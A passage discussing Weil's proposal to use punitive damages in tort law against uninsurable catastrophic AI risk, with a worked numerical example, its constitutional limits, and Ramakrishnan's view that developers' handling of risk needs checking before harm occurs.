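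Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning a sum beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large to insure. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year, but a developer with $100 billion in assets would expect to pay only $10 million of that. To make up the other $90 million, a court would have to add $9 billion to the damages for the $10 million accident.

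That is 900 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards above nine times the loss will seldom be constitutional. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil recognises that liability after the event has limits and considers other policies to fill the gaps. One is for legislators to send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Ramakrishnan, who disagrees with Weil about strict liability, also thinks liability alone is inadequate and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers handle risks before anyone is harmed.
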